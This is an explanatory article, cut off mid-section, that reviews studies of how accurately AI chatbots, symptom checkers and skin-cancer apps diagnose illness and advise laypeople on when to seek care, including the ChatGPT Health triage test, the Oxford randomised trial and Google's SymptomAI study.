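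*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. The team, based mainly at Harvard Medical School and the hospital group Mass General Brigham, tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The questions followed the order of a consultation, from listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests to making a final diagnosis and deciding on treatment. Each model worked through every case three times, which produced 16,254 answers.

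The models' failure rates often exceeded 80 percent on the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and were lowest on the final diagnosis. Each question asked for all the correct options from a set, and an answer failed if it missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. A failure rate of 80 percent therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot is completely wrong four times out of five when someone first describes her symptoms.

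Suppose a question lists ten conditions, and a model judges each one correctly 85 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right only about 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it will fail about 80 percent of such questions.

The models' average accuracy across all the questions was between 81 and 90 percent, apparently with credit for partly correct answers. On this measure, too, they did worse on the differential diagnosis than on the final one, by about 21 percentage points. The failure rates make this weakness look much larger than it is.

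Its cause is less clear. Rao and colleagues argue that LLMs settle on a single answer too early, whereas a doctor would keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model also fails if its list is too long. The final diagnosis may also be easier to score well on, since it presumably has fewer correct options and comes after much of the evidence is available.

To compare the models, Rao and colleagues plotted each one's accuracy on the five types of question as a five-sided radar chart. They then divided the area of the shape by the area that a perfect model would fill. If a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies, in order around the chart, this comes to

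score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁)/5.

Because the formula multiplies accuracies together, the scores look lower than plain accuracy would. Grok 4 had the top score, 0.78, which is what a model with about 88 percent accuracy on each of the five types would get. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the weakest models, scored 0.64, equivalent to about 80 percent on each type. The area score therefore spreads the models further apart, but it ranks them almost exactly as plain accuracy does.

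Current chatbots may do better than these results suggest. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and newer models generally beat older ones from the same company. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning modes and web search off, though many people use both. However, the cases are publicly available and may have been in some models' training data, which could have raised their scores.

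Developers run their own health tests, such as OpenAI's HealthBench. Rao and colleagues question how realistic such benchmarks are when LLMs help produce the cases and scoring. Outside results are useful alongside these tests because each developer also chooses what its own test rewards.

Outside tests can mislead too, especially small ones. In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, Grok picked the right condition as most likely in 13 of 15 cases, Gemini in 12 and ChatGPT in 9. This is weak evidence that a parent should choose Grok, because each chatbot had only one attempt at each case, and ChatGPT's 60 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 32 to 84 percent. All three were right in only 6 of the 15 cases.

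Many people want to know whether a medicine is safe or what to do about a child's fever, not which conditions they might have. An answer to such a question can be harmful without naming the wrong illness. Physicians graded 888 answers from four older chatbots to 222 questions of this general kind, on internal medicine, women's health and children's health. They judged 21.6 percent of the answers from Anthropic's Claude and 43.2 percent of those from Meta's Llama to be problematic, with GPT-4o and Gemini in between.

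CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a test with a worse result, though the researchers had written their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots answer ordinary questions poorly.

### Skin-cancer apps

With a photograph, the user doesn't have to describe what she sees. Photographs also make it easier to test diagnostic accuracy on real illness, because a laboratory can examine tissue from the same spot and determine what the illness was.

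Elizabeth Zhang and colleagues at Northwestern University tested ten skin-cancer apps, according to HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026). They used two photographs of one lesion from each of 193 patients; 83 of the lesions were cancerous or precancerous and 110 were benign. Two apps reached the researchers' threshold of 90 percent for sensitivity and one reached their threshold of 80 percent for specificity, but none reached both.

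The most sensitive app flagged 80 of the 83 dangerous lesions, and the least sensitive flagged 35. At least one app flagged every benign lesion.

The results for melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, varied even more. One app missed all 20 melanomas. Two others caught all 20, but their specificity was only 13.9 and 14.5 percent. Those percentages seem to be based on the 173 lesions that weren't melanomas. Since 63 of these were other cancers or precancers, some of the alarms counted as false were probably useful. But an app that flags most lesions gives Joan little help in deciding which mole to worry about. And with a sample of only 20 melanomas, an app could catch them all and still miss as many as one in seven in the long run.

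Berliner Zeitung's *App statt Arzt* adds that most of the photographs came from clinics and that darker skin was under-represented. The study didn't include SkinVision, which is widely used in Germany. One of the tested apps has "Skin Cancer ID" in its name, but its maker and the makers of two others told the Washington Post that their products aren't meant to diagnose skin cancer.

### From test cases to real symptoms

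Tests like these are more useful for identifying weak tools than for confirming good ones. An app that misses melanomas in clinic photographs is unlikely to do better with a photograph Joan takes in her bathroom. But a chatbot that does well on written cases has been given information that Joan may not be able to provide. The MSD cases even included examination findings and laboratory results, whereas Joan might mention the bags of compost and leave out the ache in her jaw. This may help explain why LLMs can excel at medical exams and still, as the University of Oxford (2026) warns, pose risks to people seeking help with their own symptoms.

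The mix of cases in these tests also differs from everyday life. Before searching the web, Levine and Mehrotra's participants named the right condition in 40.4 percent of emergencies and 67.4 percent of self-care cases. In a test with equal numbers of the two, they would score about 54 percent. If only one case in 20 were an emergency, they would score 66 percent without being any better at recognising either. Joan therefore can't learn much from a single accuracy figure unless she knows which illnesses it covers, and on Friday night she needs the figure for emergencies.

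In a randomised study of 2,345 Americans who had looked for information about a skin problem in the past year, an AI dermatology app helped people name conditions more accurately than a standard web search did. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) reports that accuracy improved more when the app's suggestions matched those of dermatologists. Participants became only modestly better at choosing what to do next.

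A Dutch trial tested whether an AI skin app led doctors to find more cancer. Nearly 20,000 members of one health insurance plan took part, and some received free access to the app. Over the following year, doctors diagnosed skin cancer no more often in people with access than in the others, according to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*. But those with access made more visits about lesions that turned out to be benign. If many of them rarely opened the app, its effects on regular users, good or bad, could be larger.

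## Judging urgency: when to seek care

On Friday night Joan needs to know whether she can stay at home, not whether she has a strained muscle, acid reflux or a blocked artery. Deciding whether to seek care is often easier than identifying the illness, because one action can be right for many different illnesses. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) gives the example of someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness, who should seek emergency care even before the cause is known.

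A chatbot can also diagnose correctly but triage badly. It may be right that Joan has probably strained a muscle and still be wrong to let her wait, because missing a serious condition is much worse than sending her to a doctor unnecessarily.

### How likely an emergency has to be

Let p be the probability that Joan's symptoms are an emergency. Let C be the cost of a needless trip to the emergency department, which includes the lost night, the worry and perhaps a bill. Let L be the loss from a missed emergency, meaning the extra harm she suffers because she stayed at home. If she goes, she wastes the trip with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If she stays, the expected cost is pL. Going is better when

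pL > (1 − p)C

and this rearranges to

p > C/(C + L).

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless trip, then L = 50C and the threshold for going is 1/51, or about 2 percent. Joan should go even if she is 97 percent sure that nothing serious is wrong. In the earlier invented example, a strained muscle was by far the most likely cause, but she should still go because 8 percent of people with her symptoms were having a heart attack, which is four times the threshold.

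The ratio of 50 is a value judgement, so medical knowledge alone can't determine it. Someone without insurance might put L at only 10C, which would raise the threshold to 9 percent and keep her at home with the same symptoms. Joan's C also leaves out the burden her trip puts on other patients. *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* (Kopka, Feufel and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that links crowded emergency departments to higher mortality.

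L depends on what Joan would do instead. If she would otherwise see a doctor tomorrow, L is only the harm from one night's delay. That harm is still enormous for a blocked artery but close to nothing for a cracked rib.

The threshold also shows how accurate a tool must be for its advice to wait to be useful. Take 1,000 people with Joan's symptoms, 80 of whom are having an emergency. A chatbot with 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity tells 8 of those 80 to wait, along with 736 of the other 920. Among the people it tells to wait, the risk is 8 in 744, or 1.1 percent, so Joan could reasonably follow the advice. If its sensitivity were only 50 percent, the risk would be 40 in 776, or 5.2 percent, and she should seek care whatever the chatbot answered.

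### How well people judge urgency on their own

A tool with modest sensitivity could still help people who do worse on their own. Kopka, Feufel and colleagues analysed answers from 91 American adults without medical training, who had each judged the 45 vignettes from Semigran's audit of symptom checkers.

The participants recognised only 67.5 percent of the emergencies, but correctly judged 89.6 percent of the other cases not to be emergencies. They were much more cautious about whether to seek care at all. They sent 90.5 percent of the patients who needed a professional to one, but recognised only 46.7 percent of the cases in which self-care was enough.

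Their pay may have contributed to this. Participants earned a bonus if they judged more than 58 percent of cases correctly. Spotting a heart attack counted for no more than spotting a cold, so someone who applied the 2 percent threshold would have lost money.

The participants felt certain about 79 percent of their wrong answers, so people who consult a tool only when unsure would leave most of their errors unchecked.

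*Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* compares the same participants with 15 symptom checkers. Overall accuracy was similar, at 60.9 percent for the people and 58 percent for the tools, but the tools were better at identifying emergencies, catching 80.6 percent of them. By 2020, symptom checkers had lost this advantage. They had become less cautious but no more accurate, and missed more than 40 percent of the emergencies in these vignettes, according to *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*.

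The 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues adds LLMs to the comparison. It covers 19 studies and gives these average accuracies:

| Right level of care | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-urgent visit to a doctor | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

In the LLM column, the models appear to recommend seeing a doctor for almost everything. But only four of the 19 studies tested LLMs, most often GPT-4, and 17 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect. Newer models needed separate testing.

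### The test of ChatGPT Health

The Mount Sinai team began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The researchers tested each of the 60 resulting vignettes under 16 combinations of conditions, which produced 960 responses. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as lack of insurance made care hard to reach.

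Three physicians had set the right level of urgency for each scenario, using published guidelines. In half the vignettes they accepted only one level, and the service did best on the moderately urgent ones:

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
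| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

In the other half, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels, 96 percent of the responses were acceptable.

The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6 percent of emergencies, usually rounded to 52, attracted the most attention. This was 33 of 64 responses, which came from only two scenarios in two versions each. One scenario, an asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and its responses often described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

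The other five errors concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each time, the service identified the condition but advised seeing a doctor within two days rather than going to hospital. All five errors came from the version with test results, some of which were normal enough to seem reassuring. Without those results, it advised hospital care all 16 times.

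The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies after a reviewer objected that the study had too few: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses to these cases right. The researchers concluded that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing. This is plausible but depends heavily on one asthma patient. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants barely changed the advice, so the 28 asthma errors are closer to one repeated mistake than 28 separate ones.

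The over-triage figure of about 65 percent comes from four scenarios, including a sore throat and harmless palpitations. When the patient had no test results, 95.3 percent of the responses were too urgent, compared with 34.4 percent when the patient had them. The physicians judged the same level of urgency to be right in both versions. But a person who has noticed rectal bleeding and has no examination findings has better reason to see a doctor than one whose findings are normal, so some of this caution seems sensible.

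The service's advice was less stable when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. In vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, the advice departed from the service's usual answer in 13.3 percent of responses with such a remark and 3.3 percent without one. Only 21 of the 40 departures were towards less urgent care. In clear-cut cases that needed prompt or emergency care, the remark did not significantly change how often the service recommended care that was not urgent enough.

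ChatGPT Health's confidence didn't help identify errors. It averaged 79.3 percent for correct advice and 76.1 percent for wrong advice, and within a given case it didn't predict which responses were correct.

The researchers also studied a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline. They ran seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, and collected 224 responses. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 resulting vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no test results, but in none when the message included normal results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

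Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" because they appeared more reliably in some lower-risk cases. The counts support this only weakly. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had thought of a suicide method, in 23 of 96 when the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and in 2 of 32 when the thoughts were passive. Nearly all the appearances came from two scenarios. There is much stronger evidence that the banner was unpredictable. This is a serious problem in itself, since people cannot rely on a safeguard that disappears when they paste in a normal blood test.

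### How much depended on the question

Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to answer with one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Few people consult a chatbot this way. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined how far the results depended on these instructions. They tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where they work.

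Fraile Navarro and colleagues reported one experiment in the first version of their paper, using 17 cases of their own. Five models were right 63.6 percent of the time under exam-style instructions, and 70.1 percent when the case arrived as an ordinary message and they could answer freely. The gap was much wider for one asthma case, in which three of the models chose emergency care in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when they could write an answer. The researchers concluded that natural wording improved the models' triage.

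The latest version adds a fuller replication, which reversed that result. The researchers gave six models Ramaswamy and colleagues' own 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations. They also rewrote each vignette as a patient's message containing the same facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Accuracy was 81.8 percent with the exact original prompt and slightly lower, at 78.7 percent, in natural conversation, where the models read the patient's message and answered freely. It was highest, at 84.4 percent, when the models read the patient's message but had to answer with a letter. The researchers now say that their earlier claim doesn't hold in general.

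The format mattered far more for the four vignettes behind the 52 percent figure:

| What the model read | How it answered | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Exact original prompt | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 20.8% |

In free text, the models typically told the diabetic patient without test results to check her glucose and ketones (the acids that build up without insulin) at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today". Two LLM judges, told to score the main recommendation and ignore contingencies, often recorded such answers as "within 24–48 hours". Every free-text miss on these four vignettes received that label. In 60 percent of the free-text answers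 across all 60 vignettes, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the user had to check or report.

The 50 percent and the original 52 percent are therefore both poor measures of dangerous advice. Doctors also disagree about the asthma case that dominates both figures. The physician who audited a sample of the models' answers didn't accept that this patient had to go to the emergency department, although guidelines supported Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians, who thought the patient did.

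But the format can't explain all of the under-triage. Given the exact original prompt, the six models recommended the emergency department in all 12 runs for both the asthma patient and the diabetic patient with test results. ChatGPT Health received these cases with the same instructions and under-triaged the first in 13 of 16 responses and the second in 5 of 16. The comparison is imperfect because the six models were given only the plain version of each case, but ChatGPT Health under-triaged the plain version of that asthma case too. In January 2026 it seems to have had a weakness that other models didn't share. This may be because the service ran on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, according to the study log. OpenAI may have corrected the weakness since then.

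The critics' data also strengthen one of the original findings. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of the two emergencies without test results on two models. Claude Opus 4.6 sent the diabetic patient to hospital 8 times out of 8 when nobody had played down the symptoms, but only once in 8 when somebody had. GPT-5.2 sent the patient every time. A reassuring relative can therefore stop at least one capable model from sending an emergency patient to hospital. The mixed shifts in the original study hadn't shown this clearly.

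Another of the journal's reviewers argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. This is probably true of a stroke or a throat swelling shut, but a person with asthma who can still talk, or Joan with her vague pressure, is much more likely to ask a chatbot. This makes the perfect score on textbook emergencies less reassuring, and failures on ambiguous cases deserve more attention than their small number suggests.

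A conditional answer does not remove the problem either, because it leaves part of the triage to the user. That can work well for a diabetic patient with a glucose meter, but Joan has no way to check an artery at home, so "go if it is your heart" would not help her decide whether to go.

### Asking before advising

Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard a conditional answer as the first turn of a conversation, and want future tests to let the patient reply. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, August 2026) partly does this. It contains 500 cases reconstructed from medical dialogues and patients' questions, and each case reveals the patient's information in up to three steps. At each step, the model must either ask for more information or recommend self-care, a non-urgent visit or urgent care.

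A question is worth asking only if some possible answer could move the risk across the triage threshold. A user who types only "I feel dizzy" may have skipped lunch, or may have weakness down one side of her body, and asking about weakness could distinguish the two. With Joan's chest pressure, probably nothing she could type would bring her risk below 2 percent, so a long series of questions would only delay her care.

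When the right step was to get more information, the 11 models that Hua and colleagues tested did so only 19.0 percent of the time, and 33.5 percent with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Most often they recommended a non-urgent visit to a doctor instead. They chose the right action more often when given everything the patient would disclose, in 73.9 percent of cases with the short instruction, compared with 58.4 percent across all steps.

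Part of the failure is the layout. One ChatGPT reply to the dizzy user began with advice to sit down, then gave a long list of emergency signs and ended with its questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues would probably accept this as a defensible opening, but Hua and colleagues object that a dizzy person will struggle to find the next step in it. A reply that put one urgent warning and the key question first should satisfy both groups.

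The benchmark also shows a tradeoff between missing urgent cases and raising false alarms. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8 percent of the urgent cases and wrongly recommended urgent care in 16.5 percent of the rest. Gemini Pro missed 37.3 percent but raised a false alarm in only 6.0 percent. If 50 of 1,000 users had an urgent problem, GPT-5.5 would miss about 5 of them and Gemini Pro about 19, but GPT-5.5 would send about 100 more people to urgent care needlessly. That is roughly 7 extra needless visits for each additional urgent case it catches. GPT-5.5 is therefore the better adviser for anyone who considers a missed case more than about 7 times as bad as a needless visit, and clearly better for anyone who considers it 50 times as bad.

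These estimates are rough because the test contained only 51 urgent steps. GPT-5.5 also helped construct the cases and classified every model's replies, and a length limit may have cut off some advice. The reconstructed patients disclose information more neatly than real ones do. This matters because people in a randomised trial at Oxford chose the right level of care no more often with a chatbot than without one.

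### When the likely diagnosis lowers the urgency

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of gender on ChatGPT Health's under-triage, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. Averaging over many illnesses could also hide a difference that appears only in some of them.

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) uses a single case, in which a patient describes two weeks of constant headache that painkillers don't relieve, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Wong changed only the stated age and gender, and ran each version 30 times on three models. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency room.

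| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 65 | Woman, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes the gap at age 25 to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure around the brain with no known cause. It mainly affects women of childbearing age, so it was reasonable to suspect it in a young woman. But it can permanently damage sight, and doctors usually have to rule out a tumour as well. Of Gemini's 30 answers for the young woman, 26 mentioned a mass, lesion or tumour, but none of the 30 advised her to go to the emergency room.

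The threshold rule allows different advice for men and women. If a woman's symptoms are less likely than a man's to mean something dangerous, she has less reason to seek care. But the risks of all the dangerous explanations have to be added together, including that of a likely illness that threatens her sight. A model that bases its advice only on the most probable diagnosis leaves out the risks of the others.

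The experiment doesn't prove that the models reason this way. Claude also diagnosed the condition in 26 of 30 answers for a 38-year-old woman, yet it sent her to the emergency room every time. Wong didn't have doctors judge the case, so the advice to the young man may have been too urgent, rather than the advice to the young woman not urgent enough. Many of the appointments recommended to women also came with words such as "urgent evaluation", a level of urgency missing from the three permitted actions (emergency room, appointment or self-care).

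Wong recommends that developers separate the judgement of urgency from the diagnosis. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had tried something similar on their 60 rewritten vignettes by telling the models to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon someone must see the patient. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0 percent, up from 86.7 percent when simply asked for a letter, a difference of two cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7 to 66.7 percent. Each model had only one run with the instruction, but users can't assume that adding such a line to their own questions will make the advice safer.

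## What is lost between the person and the chatbot

On Friday night Joan has to decide on her own what to type and then work out what the reply means for her. A chatbot with excellent medical knowledge can still fail her if either step goes badly.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Together with doctors, they wrote ten scenarios that someone might face at home, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use any source and mostly used Google, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. Participants then said what condition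 might explain the symptoms and chose what they would do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

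The control group's figures come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, which calls the difference between the groups in naming conditions significant. The abstract of *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* makes the milder claim that the chatbot users were no better than the control group on either question.

Each person in the trial received one scenario according to heise online, but ten according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026). The number affects how precise the percentages are, but random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair either way.

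The drop in accuracy between the models alone and people using them was smaller for choosing a course of action, partly because the models were less accurate at this to begin with. Someone who always followed the advice a model gave on the full scenario would have been right in only 56 percent of cases.

### Where the right answer went missing

The models recognised about 95 percent of the scenarios from the full text. When participants did the typing, the models named at least one relevant condition in 65 to 73 percent of conversations, according to heise online. The participants themselves then named one in at most 34 percent of cases. By this estimate, at least half of the drop from 95 to 34 percent came after a model had already mentioned a right answer.

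Before that point, information was first lost when people left out details. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, asked about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. As CNA points out, doctors spend much of their training learning which details matter, so it is unsurprising that other people leave some out.

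The models also made mistakes with the information they did receive. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who worked on the trial writes that chatbots sometimes misinterpreted key details. One model told a participant to call an emergency number with too few digits.

Bean and colleagues found that a single word, such as "suddenly", could change the chatbot's advice completely. Two participants described the same scenario, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, in slightly different words. The chatbot told one to go to the emergency room and treated the other's headache as a minor problem.

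Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. A doctor would also worry more about a headache that came on suddenly, because that can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. But if the patient didn't say how the headache began, a doctor would ask.

The participant then had to use the reply. The models often mixed good suggestions with poor ones, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. If a chatbot mentions both gallstones and indigestion, the user still has to choose between them, which is what she wanted help with. Other participants didn't notice the relevant condition or had forgotten it by the time they gave their final answer.

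It is hard to tell how much each kind of mistake contributed. CNA reports that about half of the errors seemed to come from users, who typed too little or left out the most relevant symptoms. If this estimate rests on the 30 conversations the researchers inspected by hand, the true share could range from about a third to two thirds.

The usual tests didn't reveal these failures. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on medical exam questions than their users did on the matching scenarios. Some models scored over 80 percent while their users scored below 20 percent. Tests with simulated patients, played by another AI system, didn't predict the failures either, perhaps because a simulated patient reads the whole reply and remembers it.

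### Invented symptoms and older models

The participants weren't ill, and Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford University, told CNA that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone in real pain can answer questions that the written scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to read the whole reply. But they may also be frightened, or not realise that last week's long flight matters, whereas participants had a detailed scenario on the screen. The trial's percentages could therefore be too low or too high for real patients. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because both groups worked from the same scenarios.

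Newer models have also replaced the ones in the trial. OpenAI's spokesperson said, citing internal data, that current ChatGPT models are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version. The GP in Business Standard replies that studies of newer models find the same problems, but doesn't name the studies.

More medical knowledge alone would probably not help much, since the tested models already named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of the full scenarios. To do better, a chatbot would have to get more information from the user or present its answer so that she takes it in.

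Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg questions the 94.9 percent figure. She told heise online that people with experience of LLMs had probably written the queries for the models, which makes the comparison with ordinary users somewhat misleading. This is a fair objection to the estimate of how much was lost, but it doesn't affect the finding that people with a chatbot named the condition less often than people without one.

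### When the chatbot leads the interview

Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, thinks chatbots should ask for missing details, as doctors do. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this on people with real symptoms by offering a chatbot to American users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation.

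The chatbot always ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the researchers gave it five different sets of instructions and assigned participants to them at random:

| Style | How the chatbot behaved |
|---|---|
| User-led | Answered health questions without any instruction to interview the user |
| Fixed questions | Asked set questions about location, onset, severity and so on, whatever the user replied |
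| Flexible questions | Covered the same ground but could skip irrelevant questions |
| Free interview, running list | Chose its own questions and updated its list of possible conditions at every turn |
| Free interview, final list | Chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end |

To check the lists, the researchers asked participants what a doctor or other professional had diagnosed, and 1,228 reported a diagnosis. Three family physicians reviewed 517 of these cases. They counted a list as right if the reported diagnosis was among its first five conditions.

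The two styles based on standard medical questions were right in 77.5 percent of cases and the two free interviews in 72.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, the four interviewing styles were about 28 percent more accurate than the user-led one. This means the user-led chatbot was right in about 59 percent of cases if the 28 percent is a relative increase, or about 47 percent if it refers to percentage points. The reported significance tests fit 59 percent better, provided the five groups were similar in size.

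Part of this gap may not be due to the interviews, because some user-led conversations ended without a list of conditions, and so without the right diagnosis listed. But the random assignment makes this good evidence that a chatbot gives better lists when it is instructed to ask questions first.

Breda and colleagues also compared the chatbot with physicians. For each conversation, two of the physicians each read the transcript without the chatbot's suggestions and listed five conditions. The third physician then judged all three lists without knowing their sources, and preferred the chatbot's in more than half the cases.

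The chatbot's lists were also more accurate, with an odds ratio of 2.56. Because the comparison was paired, this ratio covers only the cases in which one list contained the reported diagnosis and the other didn't. The chatbot was right in 256 of these cases for every 100 in which the physician was, which doesn't make it two and a half times as accurate overall. When the physicians felt confident in their lists, they did about as well as the chatbot.

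The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because they worked from an interview someone else had conducted and couldn't question the patient, examine her or look anything up. Breda and colleagues reply that the chatbot also did better on the transcripts that physicians judged to contain enough information. This answers part of the objection, but a doctor who sees a patient would normally do more than write a list from a transcript.

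The standard for a right answer was also weak, because participants may have misremembered or misunderstood their diagnosis, and the doctor who made it may have been wrong. Some participants already had a diagnosis when they began the conversation. Someone who knows she has gout will probably describe her symptoms in a way that points to gout, which makes the chatbot's task easier.

Before the physicians' review, the researchers removed conversations where the participant had typed fewer than ten words in total and those an AI system judged too poor for any diagnosis. This was a sensible way to compare lists, but it left out the people who had communicated worst with the chatbot, so the 72 to 78 percent doesn't show how often the chatbot would help among all the people who open it.

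Breda and colleagues checked their results on 1,509 people from a general survey panel and found accuracy within about 5 percentage points of that for Fitbit users. But the panel members had filled in a structured questionnaire, and the researchers rearranged their answers to look like a chat. The check therefore supports the chatbot's ability to diagnose from such answers, but it didn't test whether the chatbot could obtain them. All the researchers worked at Google when they did the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

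Later Gemini models produced only slightly better lists from the same transcripts. This may be because the information in a transcript limits accuracy more than the model does, although errors in the reported diagnoses would also lower every model's score. The researchers couldn't test whether the later models would have conducted better interviews.

### Why the percentages don't compare

The 34.5 percent in the Oxford study and the roughly 75 percent in the Google study measure different things, so comparing them does not show that interviewing the user solves most of the problem.

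| | Oxford trial | SymptomAI |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Written scenarios | Participants' own |
| Source of the right answer | Doctors, in advance | Diagnosis reported by the participant |
| Answer that counted | What the participant named at the end | The chatbot's list of five conditions |
| Comparison | People using other sources | Other interview styles, and physicians reading transcripts |

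A model mentioned a relevant condition in 65 to 73 percent of the Oxford conversations, which is the closest figure to SymptomAI's. Comparing these two figures removes most of the apparent difference, although the cases and standards still differ.

Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford participants' poor results largely to users giving incomplete or inaccurate information. An interview can help with that. But at least half of the Oxford loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and the Google study didn't measure what participants understood from the list or what they did next.

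Huazhong University of Science and Technology has run a much larger trial that does measure people's own answers, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (NCT07250516). According to its registry entry, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases, listed up to three possible conditions and chose one of four levels of care. They then used either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The trial has finished, but the entry gives no results.

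Everyone answered twice, so the researchers can separate what a tool contributed from what people already knew. But they excluded people who finished in under three minutes in the search group and under six in the DeepSeek group. A careless participant who took four minutes would therefore count only in the search group, which could make DeepSeek look better than it is.

### A diagnostic chatbot in a clinic

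A patient doesn't have to remember everything a chatbot told her if her doctor can read the conversation. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston chatted with AMIE, a diagnostic system from Google, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The researchers then sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor.

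AMIE's design addresses several of the failures in the Oxford trial. It chose questions to fill gaps in the information it had, then summarised that information and invited corrections before naming any conditions. At the end it checked that the patient had understood.

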